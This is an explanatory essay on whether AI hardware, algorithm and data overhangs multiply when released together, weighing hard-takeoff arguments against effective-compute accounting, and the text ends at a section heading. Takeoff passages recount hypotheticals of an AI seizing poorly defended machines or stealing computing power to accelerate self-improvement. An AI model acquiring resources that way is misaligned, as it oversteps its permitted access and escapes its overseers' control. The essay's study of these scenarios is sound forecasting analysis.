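# Do hardware, algorithm and data overhangs multiply when they are released together?

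## What an overhang is and what it means for gains to multiply

Developers make artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable mainly by using more computing hardware, better algorithms, and more or better training data. An overhang is a stock of one of these inputs that exists, or that someone could obtain cheaply, but that nobody yet uses for AI. For example, if the price of chips fell to a tenth, a laboratory could use the overhang in hardware by buying more of them. The laboratory might also adopt a training method that needs a tenth of the computation, and a publisher might open an archive of text that no AI system has learned from. Any one of these changes would improve the laboratory's next system. It is less clear whether all three in one year would improve it by more than the same three spread over a decade, or whether such years happen often enough to matter.

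### Three kinds of unused stock

Most writing about overhangs concerns hardware. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, uses the term for a situation where enough computers to run many powerful AI systems exist by the time anyone writes the software. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes how this could happen. Computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find, so a large amount of cheap hardware is waiting when someone finds them. A smaller hardware overhang exists when a laboratory has machines it could move from other work to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that, by moving a larger share of their machines to training, leading laboratories could keep increasing their training computation fivefold a year for another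 one to two years, even if their total supply of chips grew more slowly.

An algorithm overhang is a method that researchers have invented, or could invent with little effort, but that nobody has put to serious use. An example would be a training technique that has appeared in a journal but has only been run on small models. AI Impacts describes an extreme case as the alternative to a hardware overhang. In that case, the software for powerful AI arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first such systems are costly and rare.

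A data overhang is material that a system could learn from but has not, such as a library of scanned books or a hospital's archive of images. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls this "content". A machine that became able to read well might quickly go through the whole internet and become much better. The same chapter also covers hardware and algorithm overhangs. A project might buy orders of magnitude more hardware (each order is a factor of ten), or someone might find one last key insight when everything else is ready.

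A commenter on that guide points out that an AI project able to gain a great deal from reading the internet would probably have read most of it while becoming that capable. The same applies to cheap hardware. An overhang therefore requires something that keeps the resource from being used sooner, such as too high a price, a legal ban, or a missing piece without which the resource is useless for now. Cheap chips, for example, do little for AI until an algorithm can exploit them. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, defines the term by that missing piece, as new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

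"Overhang" has other meanings too. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses it for how far leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, for example after a government lifted a cap on training. A comment on *Taboo "compute overhang"* uses it only when the decisive algorithm arrives before anyone has done the largest training runs they could. Some writers mean hardware for running many copies of a finished system, and others mean hardware for training a better one. The arithmetic below is about training.

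### Release and discontinuity

An overhang is released when developers start to use it, which raises capability. This can happen years after the stock formed. The chips may have sat in gaming computers, or the books on a server, for a decade. One release can also set off another, as when a new algorithm gives existing chips a new use.

A release may or may not produce a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work) uses this word for an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, AI Impacts found a discontinuity of a bit over five years in a series of ratings for chess programs in 2007. The measure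 depends on judgement, since somebody has to decide how to extend the old trend. It also doesn't identify causes, as a jump of five years might come from one large advance or from several middling ones that happened to arrive at the same time.

### A common unit for chips, methods and data

To tell whether gains multiply, we need to express the gains from a cheaper chip, a better method and a new dataset in the same unit. That unit is usually training computation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, is estimated to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

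Cheaper chips translate into this unit directly, because a fixed budget buys more operations. Methods and data need a conversion. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use one that they call the compute-equivalent gain, and it takes four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of computation C, without the improvement, and measure how well it performs.
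2. Train with the same C, add the improvement, and measure again.
3. Work out how much computation, C′, the unimproved approach would have needed to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5. In one of their cases, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) wrote a hundred answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the most promising. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no checker. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain from checking was more than 26.

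The unit is convenient, but the same improvement can have very different values on different tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers was worth a factor of about 1,700 on a test of competition mathematics and a factor of 5 on one of school word problems, and they considered some of their highest figures implausible. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the same concern about the whole approach, that a gain defined at a given "level of performance" may depend on the test that sets the level.

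The compute-equivalent gain can also depend on the size of the training run, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function f(C). If the old method needs computation C to reach some score, the new one needs only C/f(C). For some methods f hardly changes with C, while for others, called scale-dependent algorithms, it grows. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it displaced. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. A claim that a method gives a tenfold gain therefore needs to specify the test and the scale.

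Effective compute puts the pieces together. It is training computation multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the software uses it, relative to the software of some reference year. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on how quickly AI might come to automate most mental work, gives the identity in this form:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

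If software in 2025 is ten times as efficient as in 2020, a 2025 training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms.

This formula has no separate term for data, which Open Philanthropy lists as a limitation of its model. Others treat data as part of software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts filtering training data as a software innovation, along with changes in network design, because either one lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) objects to this grouping. Its author thinks, from experience and without detailed evidence, that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data, and wants separate terms for compute, algorithms and data. Separating them is useful for studying overhangs because a dataset and a training method can come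 into use at different times and for different reasons. The identity still holds if software efficiency is split into a factor for methods and a factor for data, provided that the two multiply, which needs checking.

### Ten times ten times ten

If the laboratory from the opening example keeps its budget fixed and starts with an effective compute of 1, chips at a tenth of the price raise its effective compute to 10. The new training method, with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, raises it to 100. If the archive of text is also worth a factor of 10, the total is 1,000.

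Each of the three changes is a tenfold improvement. The base-ten logarithm of 10 is 1, so together they contribute 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 orders of magnitude, and none counts for more because the others came first. In raw units, the first change added 9, the second 90 and the third 900, because each multiplied a larger starting number. Growth rates also add, so Open Philanthropy can sum the growth rates of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the growth rate of effective compute.

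The logarithmic view is usually the better guide to what users would notice. A factor of 1,000 in effective compute does not make a system a thousand times as capable. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and training computation, generally show that each further improvement requires multiplying the computation. To fill gaps in their evidence, Davidson and colleagues assumed that test scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. On that assumption, the third tenfold gain improves the score by as much as the first did, even though it adds a hundred times as much effective compute. The assumption is rough, and they suspected it caused some of their implausible figures. A particular skill may also appear quite suddenly as computation grows.

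If the gains multiply exactly, their timing affects how fast progress happens but not the total. If the cheap chips arrive in one year, the method five years later and the archive five years after that, the laboratory still ends at 1,000.

How quickly the gains arrive can matter a great deal. Suppose that effective compute had been growing tenfold every two years. If all three gains arrived in one year, they would deliver six years of ordinary progress at once, a discontinuity slightly larger than the one in chess. Spread over a decade with no other progress, the same gains would fall short of the old trend. A sharp jump is therefore poor evidence that the inputs strengthened one another, because gains that simply multiply would also produce one if they happened to arrive together.

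### When the product is wrong

Gains need not multiply exactly. Davidson and colleagues warn that the gains from their techniques and from larger training runs may "interact and compound in nontrivial ways", and mention that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps large models more than small ones. A simple number captures such departures. Take the gain from several improvements together and divide it by the product of the gains that each would bring alone. The result is the interaction ratio, which is this text's own label and not an established term. Three invented cases show how it works:

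| Improvements | Gains when used alone | Product | Gain together | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips and a new method | 10 and 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| A new method and a large archive that the old method could barely use | 4 and 3 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| A new method and a cleaned dataset that mostly cure the same fault | 5 and 4 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

Economists call the inputs complements in the second case and substitutes in the third. Complements are each worth more when there is more of the other. Substitutes can replace each other, so having one makes the other worth less. Here, an input's "worth" is the factor by which it multiplies effective compute. In raw units, even the first case would look like complements, since the method adds 9 units of effective compute on the old chips and 90 on the new ones. An interaction ratio above 1 is a stricter test because it requires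 the method to multiply effective compute by a larger factor when the other input is present. Real ratios can be well below 1, as in one set of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, where the ratio was about 0.36.

A ratio of 2 means that two inputs together multiply output by twice the product of their separate gains, whether or not they arrive at the same time. In the second row of the table, a laboratory that adopts the method first gains a factor of 4, and when it adds the archive years later it gains a further factor of 6, where the archive alone would have brought 3. If the archive comes first, the factors are 3 and then 8. The total is 24 in either order, and also if the laboratory adopts both at once. The ratio affects the size of the last step and the error a forecaster makes by measuring each input separately and multiplying. Simultaneous release would raise the total only if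 the timing changed the inputs themselves. For example, three advances in one year might attract money that the same advances in separate years would not, or, if the releases were spread out, old chips might wear out before the right algorithm came along.

### Two questions and four views

The problem therefore involves two questions. The first is how gains combine, which can be studied with experiments and scaling laws and expressed as an interaction ratio. The second is how often releases coincide, which depends on history and chance. Answering one does not answer the other, because two inputs could be strong complements but never come into use in the same decade, or multiply exactly and regularly come into use together.

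People who have thought about overhangs tend to hold one of four views. Some expect coincident releases to cause jumps, because large stocks can build up unnoticed until one missing piece makes them all usable. Others add up the orders of magnitude, divide by the usual yearly pace, and conclude that combined releases amount to a few years of ordinary progress. A third group doubts that the releases are coincidences, since advances in hardware, algorithms and data cause one another. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, suggest that growing training budgets, more than the passage of time, may explain most measured progress in algorithms. A fourth group attributes convergence to hindsight, because people start from a famous success, look back for its inputs, and never count the years in which the same inputs came together and little happened.

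## The view that releases together cause a jump

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson online about how suddenly such AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from slow progress to far beyond human ability too quickly for people to react, mainly because it might learn to improve itself. He also argued that the world had built up stocks of computing power and data that nobody knew how to use for thinking, and that the right discovery could make them usable all at once. Others have since developed this second argument, sometimes without assuming that the AI improves itself.

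### How one missing piece holds back the rest

Suppose a capable AI requires fast chips, a large archive of text and a learning algorithm, and researchers have everything except the algorithm. More chips or more text would do little for AI. Both stocks grow anyway, because people buy chips for games and office work and publish text for one another to read. When someone finds the algorithm, both stocks become useful for AI in the same month, even though they took decades to accumulate. This timing doesn't depend on luck, because the algorithm is what releases them. Capability rises by the combined effect of all three, and someone tracking AI's progress would have seen almost none beforehand.

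Yudkowsky described both kinds of stock in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts from the debate. Processors at the time ran at about 2 billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, so a processor could do sequential steps about 20 million times faster. He suspected a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person, even if the cluster had less total computing power than a brain. Since nobody knew how to write that program, he thought "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt". For data, his example was the experimental results that scientists have gathered but use inefficiently. He didn't estimate what either stock was worth. A commenter objected to the comparison of speeds because a brain has billions of slow cells working at the same time.

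Yudkowsky's evidence that one last piece can matter so much came from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, but their abilities are very different. He took this as a light hint that general intelligence may resemble a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". But he also noted that the two lines separated long enough ago for many improvements to add up, and that evolution can't build a machine that does nothing until its final part is in place.

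In an earlier post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he described two ways in which one advance could lead to many others. An insight is knowledge that makes many kinds of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. In a cascade, one advance makes the next possible, as when farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Progress can then look sudden even if effort stays constant. In the overhang argument, the missing algorithm would be an insight, and its discovery would start a cascade as people moved chips and data to the new use.

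### Why a later breakthrough meets a larger stock

The missing piece also affects timing. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a forecast by several AI researchers that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The researchers reasoned that computing power greater than the human brain's would become cheap within a few decades, and that programmers would write human-level AI within two decades after that. Critics usually dispute the second step, because having powerful hardware doesn't mean knowing how to write the software.

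Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised his and Shulman's view of what would follow if software were the obstacle. (A singularity here is a period of explosive growth in machine intelligence.) He noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He suggested that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

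If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need about as much hardware as its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, so further growth will have to wait for more or better chips. If the software comes late, hardware will have passed the necessary level years earlier, and the developers can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version.

A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that in year 0 a laboratory's whole budget would pay for exactly one human-level AI if the software existed. If the software arrives ten years later, the same budget pays for:

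2^(years of delay ÷ years per doubling) = 2^(10 ÷ 2) = 32 copies

A delay of four years would give 4 copies, and a delay of twenty years would give 1,024. The number of copies depends on the world's stock of chips as well as one laboratory's budget. *Why we need friendly AI* describes developers copying the software onto all the cheap hardware available, until AIs outnumber people.

Since these gains only multiply, a laboratory that had the software from year 0 would also run 32 copies by year 10, after passing through 2, 4, 8 and 16. It would probably be further ahead, because its AIs would have done useful work for a decade. A laboratory that first gets the software in year 10 goes straight to 32 copies, so everyone else has less time to prepare. Sandberg's main worry was that most societies would be unprepared for a late and sharp breakthrough, and that developers would be tempted to compromise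 on safety to be first. He also found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

The available capacity may also grow quickly just after the breakthrough, since the first version of a program is often wasteful. If engineers found a way to run it on a thousandth of the hardware, and a government paid for a thousand times as much hardware, the two gains would multiply. The developers would have a million times the original capacity without any help from the AI.

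### How a release could start a chain reaction

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, puts idle stocks into a more general formula for the growth of an AI's intelligence:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance, because buying chips or feeding in existing text is easier than inventing something. Bostrom also expected that an AI near human level would attract interest and money, which would raise optimization power. If recalcitrance fell to a tenth while optimization power rose tenfold, intelligence would grow a hundred times as fast. He thought the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, although he didn't exclude decades.

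A participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that hardware and content overhangs are one-off events, because a laboratory can read the internet only once, and after that its next improvement is as hard to find as before. Yudkowsky had already described how a one-off gain could have lasting effects. In *Hard Takeoff*, he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned changes to itself will take fifty years. It then obtains 10,000 times as much computing power by renting machines or taking over badly defended ones. He guessed that with a middling algorithm, the AI might improve itself only ten times faster, which would cut fifty years to five. But every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it would contribute more to finding the next one.

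Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The reaction grows if the average number of further splits, k, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With 57 layers and the control rods far enough out, k was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. At a k of 0.9994, the reaction would have levelled off. For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, and a large release might push it past 1.

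The comparison shows that a small addition can have a very large effect in a system whose output feeds back into it, but it gives no reason to think that AI research is close to the point where this would happen. As one commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* pointed out, Fermi could use a precise theory to predict which layer would matter, and Yudkowsky offered nothing comparable for AI. Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the path of a hard takeoff quantitatively, and made only qualitative predictions.

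### A cheap learning method in a world of data centres

Yudkowsky and Bostrom made these arguments before companies were filling data centres with chips for large language models. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, argues for a jump under these newer conditions in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never manage certain long projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue, and that someone will eventually find a different learning algorithm that can.

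He offers the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as proof that such an algorithm exists. He sees it as a more or less uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. The whole brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it lets people farm, do science or learn to pilot a new kind of robot within hours.

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card would have about enough computing power to train and run a human-level AI of this kind. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. These figures depend on his views about what the brain computes, which many researchers would dispute. If he is right, the chips that companies bought for language models are a huge overhang for a method that nobody has yet. He expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds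 of millions of human-level AIs by the time the method arrives. Most of those chips are in use now, but their owners could switch them to the new method by loading different software.

This stock also grows faster than the one in the delay calculation, because companies buy more chips each year as well as better ones. At the fivefold yearly growth rate in Epoch AI's analysis of lead times, the largest training runs would grow 625-fold in four years. By Byrnes's figure, the computation for one of the largest runs in 2026 would be enough to train more than 600,000 human-level AIs.

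Byrnes also expects it to take very little research to get from the first version that looks at all impressive to one that far surpasses people in almost every field. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, which thirty people could finish within a year. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. Because he thinks so little research is needed, he expects a sharp jump even if the AI doesn't improve itself.

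A new method might also change how much each additional chip helps. In Yudkowsky's chess example, a program such as Deep Blue, which searches through possible moves, usually needs exponentially more searching to keep gaining rating points at the same pace, whereas people seem to gain about as much from each additional hour of study. He thought this was because people learn the regularities of the game. If so, additional chips should help an algorithm that can find regularities more than one that mostly searches.

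In an extreme version of this view, the inputs would be very strong complements. Suppose that each doubling of computation improves a system as much with the new method as a 1,000-fold increase does with the old one. The 32-fold hardware stock from the delay calculation is five doublings, so with the new method it would be equivalent to a 1,000⁵-fold, or 10¹⁵-fold, increase with the old one. The interaction ratio would be 10¹⁵ ÷ 32, or about 30 trillion.

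The result depends heavily on which method is the reference. An engineer who used the new method as the reference would record only a 32-fold gain from the hardware. If no amount of computation could bring the old method to the new one's level, the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value. Measured cases, such as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, are also much milder than this.

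### What would have to be true

An overhang can make a jump larger, but some other sudden change has to start it. If methods improve gradually, and each new one can use a little more of the available computing power, developers will use up the surplus along the way. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* suggested that AI below human level might be unable to read, so the world's text would stay unused until the right algorithm appeared. But the same participant saw that the sudden ability to read would still need explaining, and that the explanation "can't rely on the resource overhang". Language models have since learned from much of the internet, before any AI could match people at everything.

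Byrnes explains a sudden change by arguing that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers either have or lack. The cortex is good evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that the algorithm would go from useless to powerful in one step, because a half-right version might be half as useful. Against this, Byrnes points out that neuroscientists already have dozens of partial theories of the cortex, and that the simulations built on them are toy models with no practical use.

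The stock of unused hardware also has to be large compared with what the discoverer already has. Another suggestion in the reading group was that a human-level AI could earn or steal computing power for its developers. This would greatly help nine people in a basement, but a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would already have most of the hardware it could use.

Finally, the stock has to last until the missing piece arrives. People who expect combined releases to bring only a few years of ordinary progress mainly object that a weaker version of the same method could attract money and use up the spare chips first. One reply is that a new method often starts out worse than its rivals and gets little money while it remains worse, even if it's improving quickly. On this account, early cars drew few resources away from horses, so people had a lot to switch over once cars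 became good.

It may still seem strange that a much better algorithm could remain undiscovered when it would be worth so much. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier, though he gives exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also compares the search for the algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture with a million-dollar prize. Companies have spent billions on AI, and Byrnes says he doesn't know whether spending as much on the Riemann hypothesis would have produced a proof by now.

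## The view that combined releases amount to a few years of ordinary progress

Yudkowsky and Byrnes argue from what a brain can do with modest hardware, while others argue from how quickly AI already improves as developers add computation and refine their software. At the current pace, a combined release worth a factor of 1,000 would bring gains forward by only two or three years.

### How the accounting came to multiply

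Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, did much to establish the practice of multiplying hardware gains by software gains. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they measured how much less computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained newer designs until each equalled AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They calculated the computation used to train each design by multiplying the operations per photograph by the number of photographs in one pass through the collection and by the number of passes.

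EfficientNet, from 2019, matched AlexNet with 22 times fewer passes through the training data and half as many operations per pass, so it took 44 times less computation. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, by which computing power doubles every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. The factor of 44 depends on some arbitrary details, such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30.

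Hernandez and Brown then combined this trend with the growth of the largest training runs, which used 300,000 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2012. Algorithms had become 25 times as efficient by 2018, so they estimated that effective compute had grown by a factor of 300,000 × 25, or 7.5 million. They multiplied the two figures because researchers had more computation and could also do more with each unit of it. In a post about the work, OpenAI presents it as an observation that the two kinds of gain are "multiplicative".

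Nobody had observed the product of the compute and algorithmic gains. The factor of 25 came from training networks to AlexNet's level, which is modest by later standards, and Hernandez and Brown applied it to runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. Checking the product would have required scaling up the methods of 2012 to the size of the largest runs in 2018. Hernandez and Brown described this part of their paper as more speculative than the rest.

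They also warned that gains from several algorithms might combine in ways that are hard to predict. Batch normalization, a way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, had cut training computation 14-fold in one earlier test. GoogLeNet, a design with sparser connections, was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. If these gains multiplied, the total would be about 60-fold, but ShuffleNet, which used both ideas and others, gained only 25-fold. The comparison is loose because the 14-fold figure comes from a different accuracy target.

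Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy used the multiplication to forecast how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of mental work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. Since the growth rates add, he could divide the increase in effective compute needed by its total yearly growth, both measured in orders of magnitude. His best guess was that the transition needed 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. In a simple version of the model, effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition took 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. Versions in which AI speeds up research and the economy gave a median of about three years.

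### Software gains inside a scaling law

Davidson needed an estimate of how fast software improves. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced one by adding the passage of time to a scaling law. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called Penn Treebank. With t for the number of years since a reference year, their equation is:

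L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b·t)

The terms have the following meanings:

- L is the model's error when it predicts the next piece of text, and E is the part of that error that no amount of training would remove.
- N is the number of parameters. A ÷ N^α is the error that comes from the model's limited size, and α determines how quickly this error shrinks as the model grows.
- D is the amount of training text. B ÷ D^β is the error that comes from limited data, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it.
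- The factors e^(−a·t) and e^(−b·t) reduce the two errors as the years pass, even if N and D stay the same. They represent better use of parameters and of data.

The researchers estimated the constants A and B along with the exponents and the yearly rates. They usually set E to zero because their data couldn't determine it.

A model built t years after the reference year performs as if it had N × e^(a·t/α) parameters and D × e^(b·t/β) of data. Since training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, this gives:

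effective compute = 6 × N × D × e^((a/α + b/β)·t)

The last factor is the gain from software. It depends on the date but not on N or D, so a small training run and a huge one get the same software gain in the same year. The interaction ratio between software and computation is therefore always 1. The researchers put multiplication into the equation before they estimated anything, as Davidson did with his, so it is an assumption of these models rather than a result.

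The data don't test this well either. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that the gain from software can depend on the size of the run. These fitted almost as well as their preferred equation. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which used a similar method for image recognition, notes that some new algorithms are better at any scale while others are adaptations to new hardware. To settle the matter, researchers would need to train models with both old and new methods, using several amounts of computation for each.

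Multiplying hardware factors together has a firmer basis than multiplying hardware gains by algorithmic gains, because the hardware factors multiply by definition and no such identity links chips to algorithms. Apart from idle time, the number of operations in a training run is the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the length of the run. Epoch AI analysed large runs since 2018 and found that chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. For runs where all three figures were known, their product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the 4.17-fold growth in training computation estimated directly.

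With their preferred equation, Ho and colleagues estimated that software doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is about 2.7-fold growth a year, which people often round to 3. Their results imply a software gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training computation grew about a millionfold over the same period, so together they increased effective compute about 22 billion-fold. But Ho and colleagues never directly observed a software gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they cautioned that recent methods might bring little benefit to small models.

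### When laboratories choose how much to compute

The equation also gives every laboratory the same software quality in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can distort the estimated rate of progress. Some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and the published data don't fully record the difference. Laboratories may also choose how much data and computation to use after learning from small experiments how good their algorithms are. The size of a training run is then correlated with the unrecorded quality of its software.

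Suppose the laboratories with the most data also have the best hidden algorithms. Their models make fewer errors for both reasons, but someone who fits the equation will attribute the whole improvement to data. Data will seem more useful than it is, and the estimate of software progress will be too low. Conversely, a laboratory with excellent algorithms may stop at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead of its competitors. This makes data look less useful and software progress look faster. Whitfill gave arguments for both patterns and didn't claim to know which is more common.

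He simulated the problem using the dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of software progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to guess.

Some evidence suggests that the real estimates are too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is b ÷ β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models they studied, but one of them later conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that the criticism was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If it applied in full to all software progress,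 a gain of 3-fold a year would shrink to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13-fold.

### Turning a release into years

With a yearly growth rate for effective compute, anyone can convert a release into time:

years of progress = log(size of release) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Training computation for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If software improves 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold release equals about 2.6 years of progress (log 1,000 ÷ log 15). A five-year jump, about the size of the one in chess, would require a factor of about 760,000, and a ten-year jump would require about 6 × 10¹¹.

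Later estimates of software progress are mostly higher than 3-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and estimated a software gain of about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The writer in Epoch AI's newsletter guessed 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, once training after the main stage is included. He was uneasy about that number because it implies a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models with fairly similar designs. He thought better data might explain much of the gain.

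The table shows what these rates imply if training computation keeps growing 5-fold a year. The first row applies Whitfill's possible correction in full.

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years of progress in a 1,000-fold release | Release needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13-fold | 5.6-fold | 4.0 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 2.6 | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 2.0 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
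| 10-fold | 50-fold | 1.8 | 1 × 10¹⁷ |

Uncertainty about software progress has a limited effect on the estimate for a thousandfold release. Even without software progress, growth in computation would produce the same gain in 4.3 years, so the release would be worth at most 4.3 years of ordinary progress.

A calculation on the capability scale gives a similar answer without using the disputed software rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that within a family of models sharing the same algorithms and data, capability rose by about 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation. A thousandfold increase in computation would therefore add 0.168 × 6.9, or about 1.16 units, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so this gain is worth about 2.1 years of progress. The slope comes from only three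 families of Meta's Llama models, but their individual slopes give estimates from 1.5 to 2.5 years.

A release also replaces some ordinary progress. Chip performance per dollar already improves by about 49% a year, so the trend already includes part of any fall in chip prices. Suppose a laboratory gains a factor of 1,000 over one year and makes no other improvements. Effective compute would have grown 15-fold anyway, so the laboratory ends the year about 67 times above the trend, which is a lead of only 1.6 years.

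Some well-known advances look small by this measure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the Transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, equal to nearly two years of progress in algorithms. The same gain equals only about nine months of growth in effective compute, which also includes growth in computation and rises 15-fold a year. A summary by Epoch AI puts the Chinchilla scaling laws, which changed how developers balance model size against data, at 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. Their compute-equivalent gain was between 2 and 4. If it multiplied with the Transformer's central estimate, the combined gain would be at most 29-fold, or about 1.2 years of growth in effective compute.

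The number of years of progress a combined release amounts to depends heavily on the period. Before 2012, the largest training runs grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law. At that rate, a factor of 1,000 takes about twenty years, or eight if algorithms also double in efficiency every 16 months. Because training runs now grow faster, a release that would have been an enormous discontinuity in 2010 could be a fairly small one today.

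The same release could again be worth more years of ordinary progress if that progress slows. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. Training time has been growing about 1.4-fold a year. If that growth stopped and developers didn't make up for it, computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a thousandfold release would be worth 2.9 years instead of 2.6. Developers might make up for it by using more chips.

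### Weaker systems that come first

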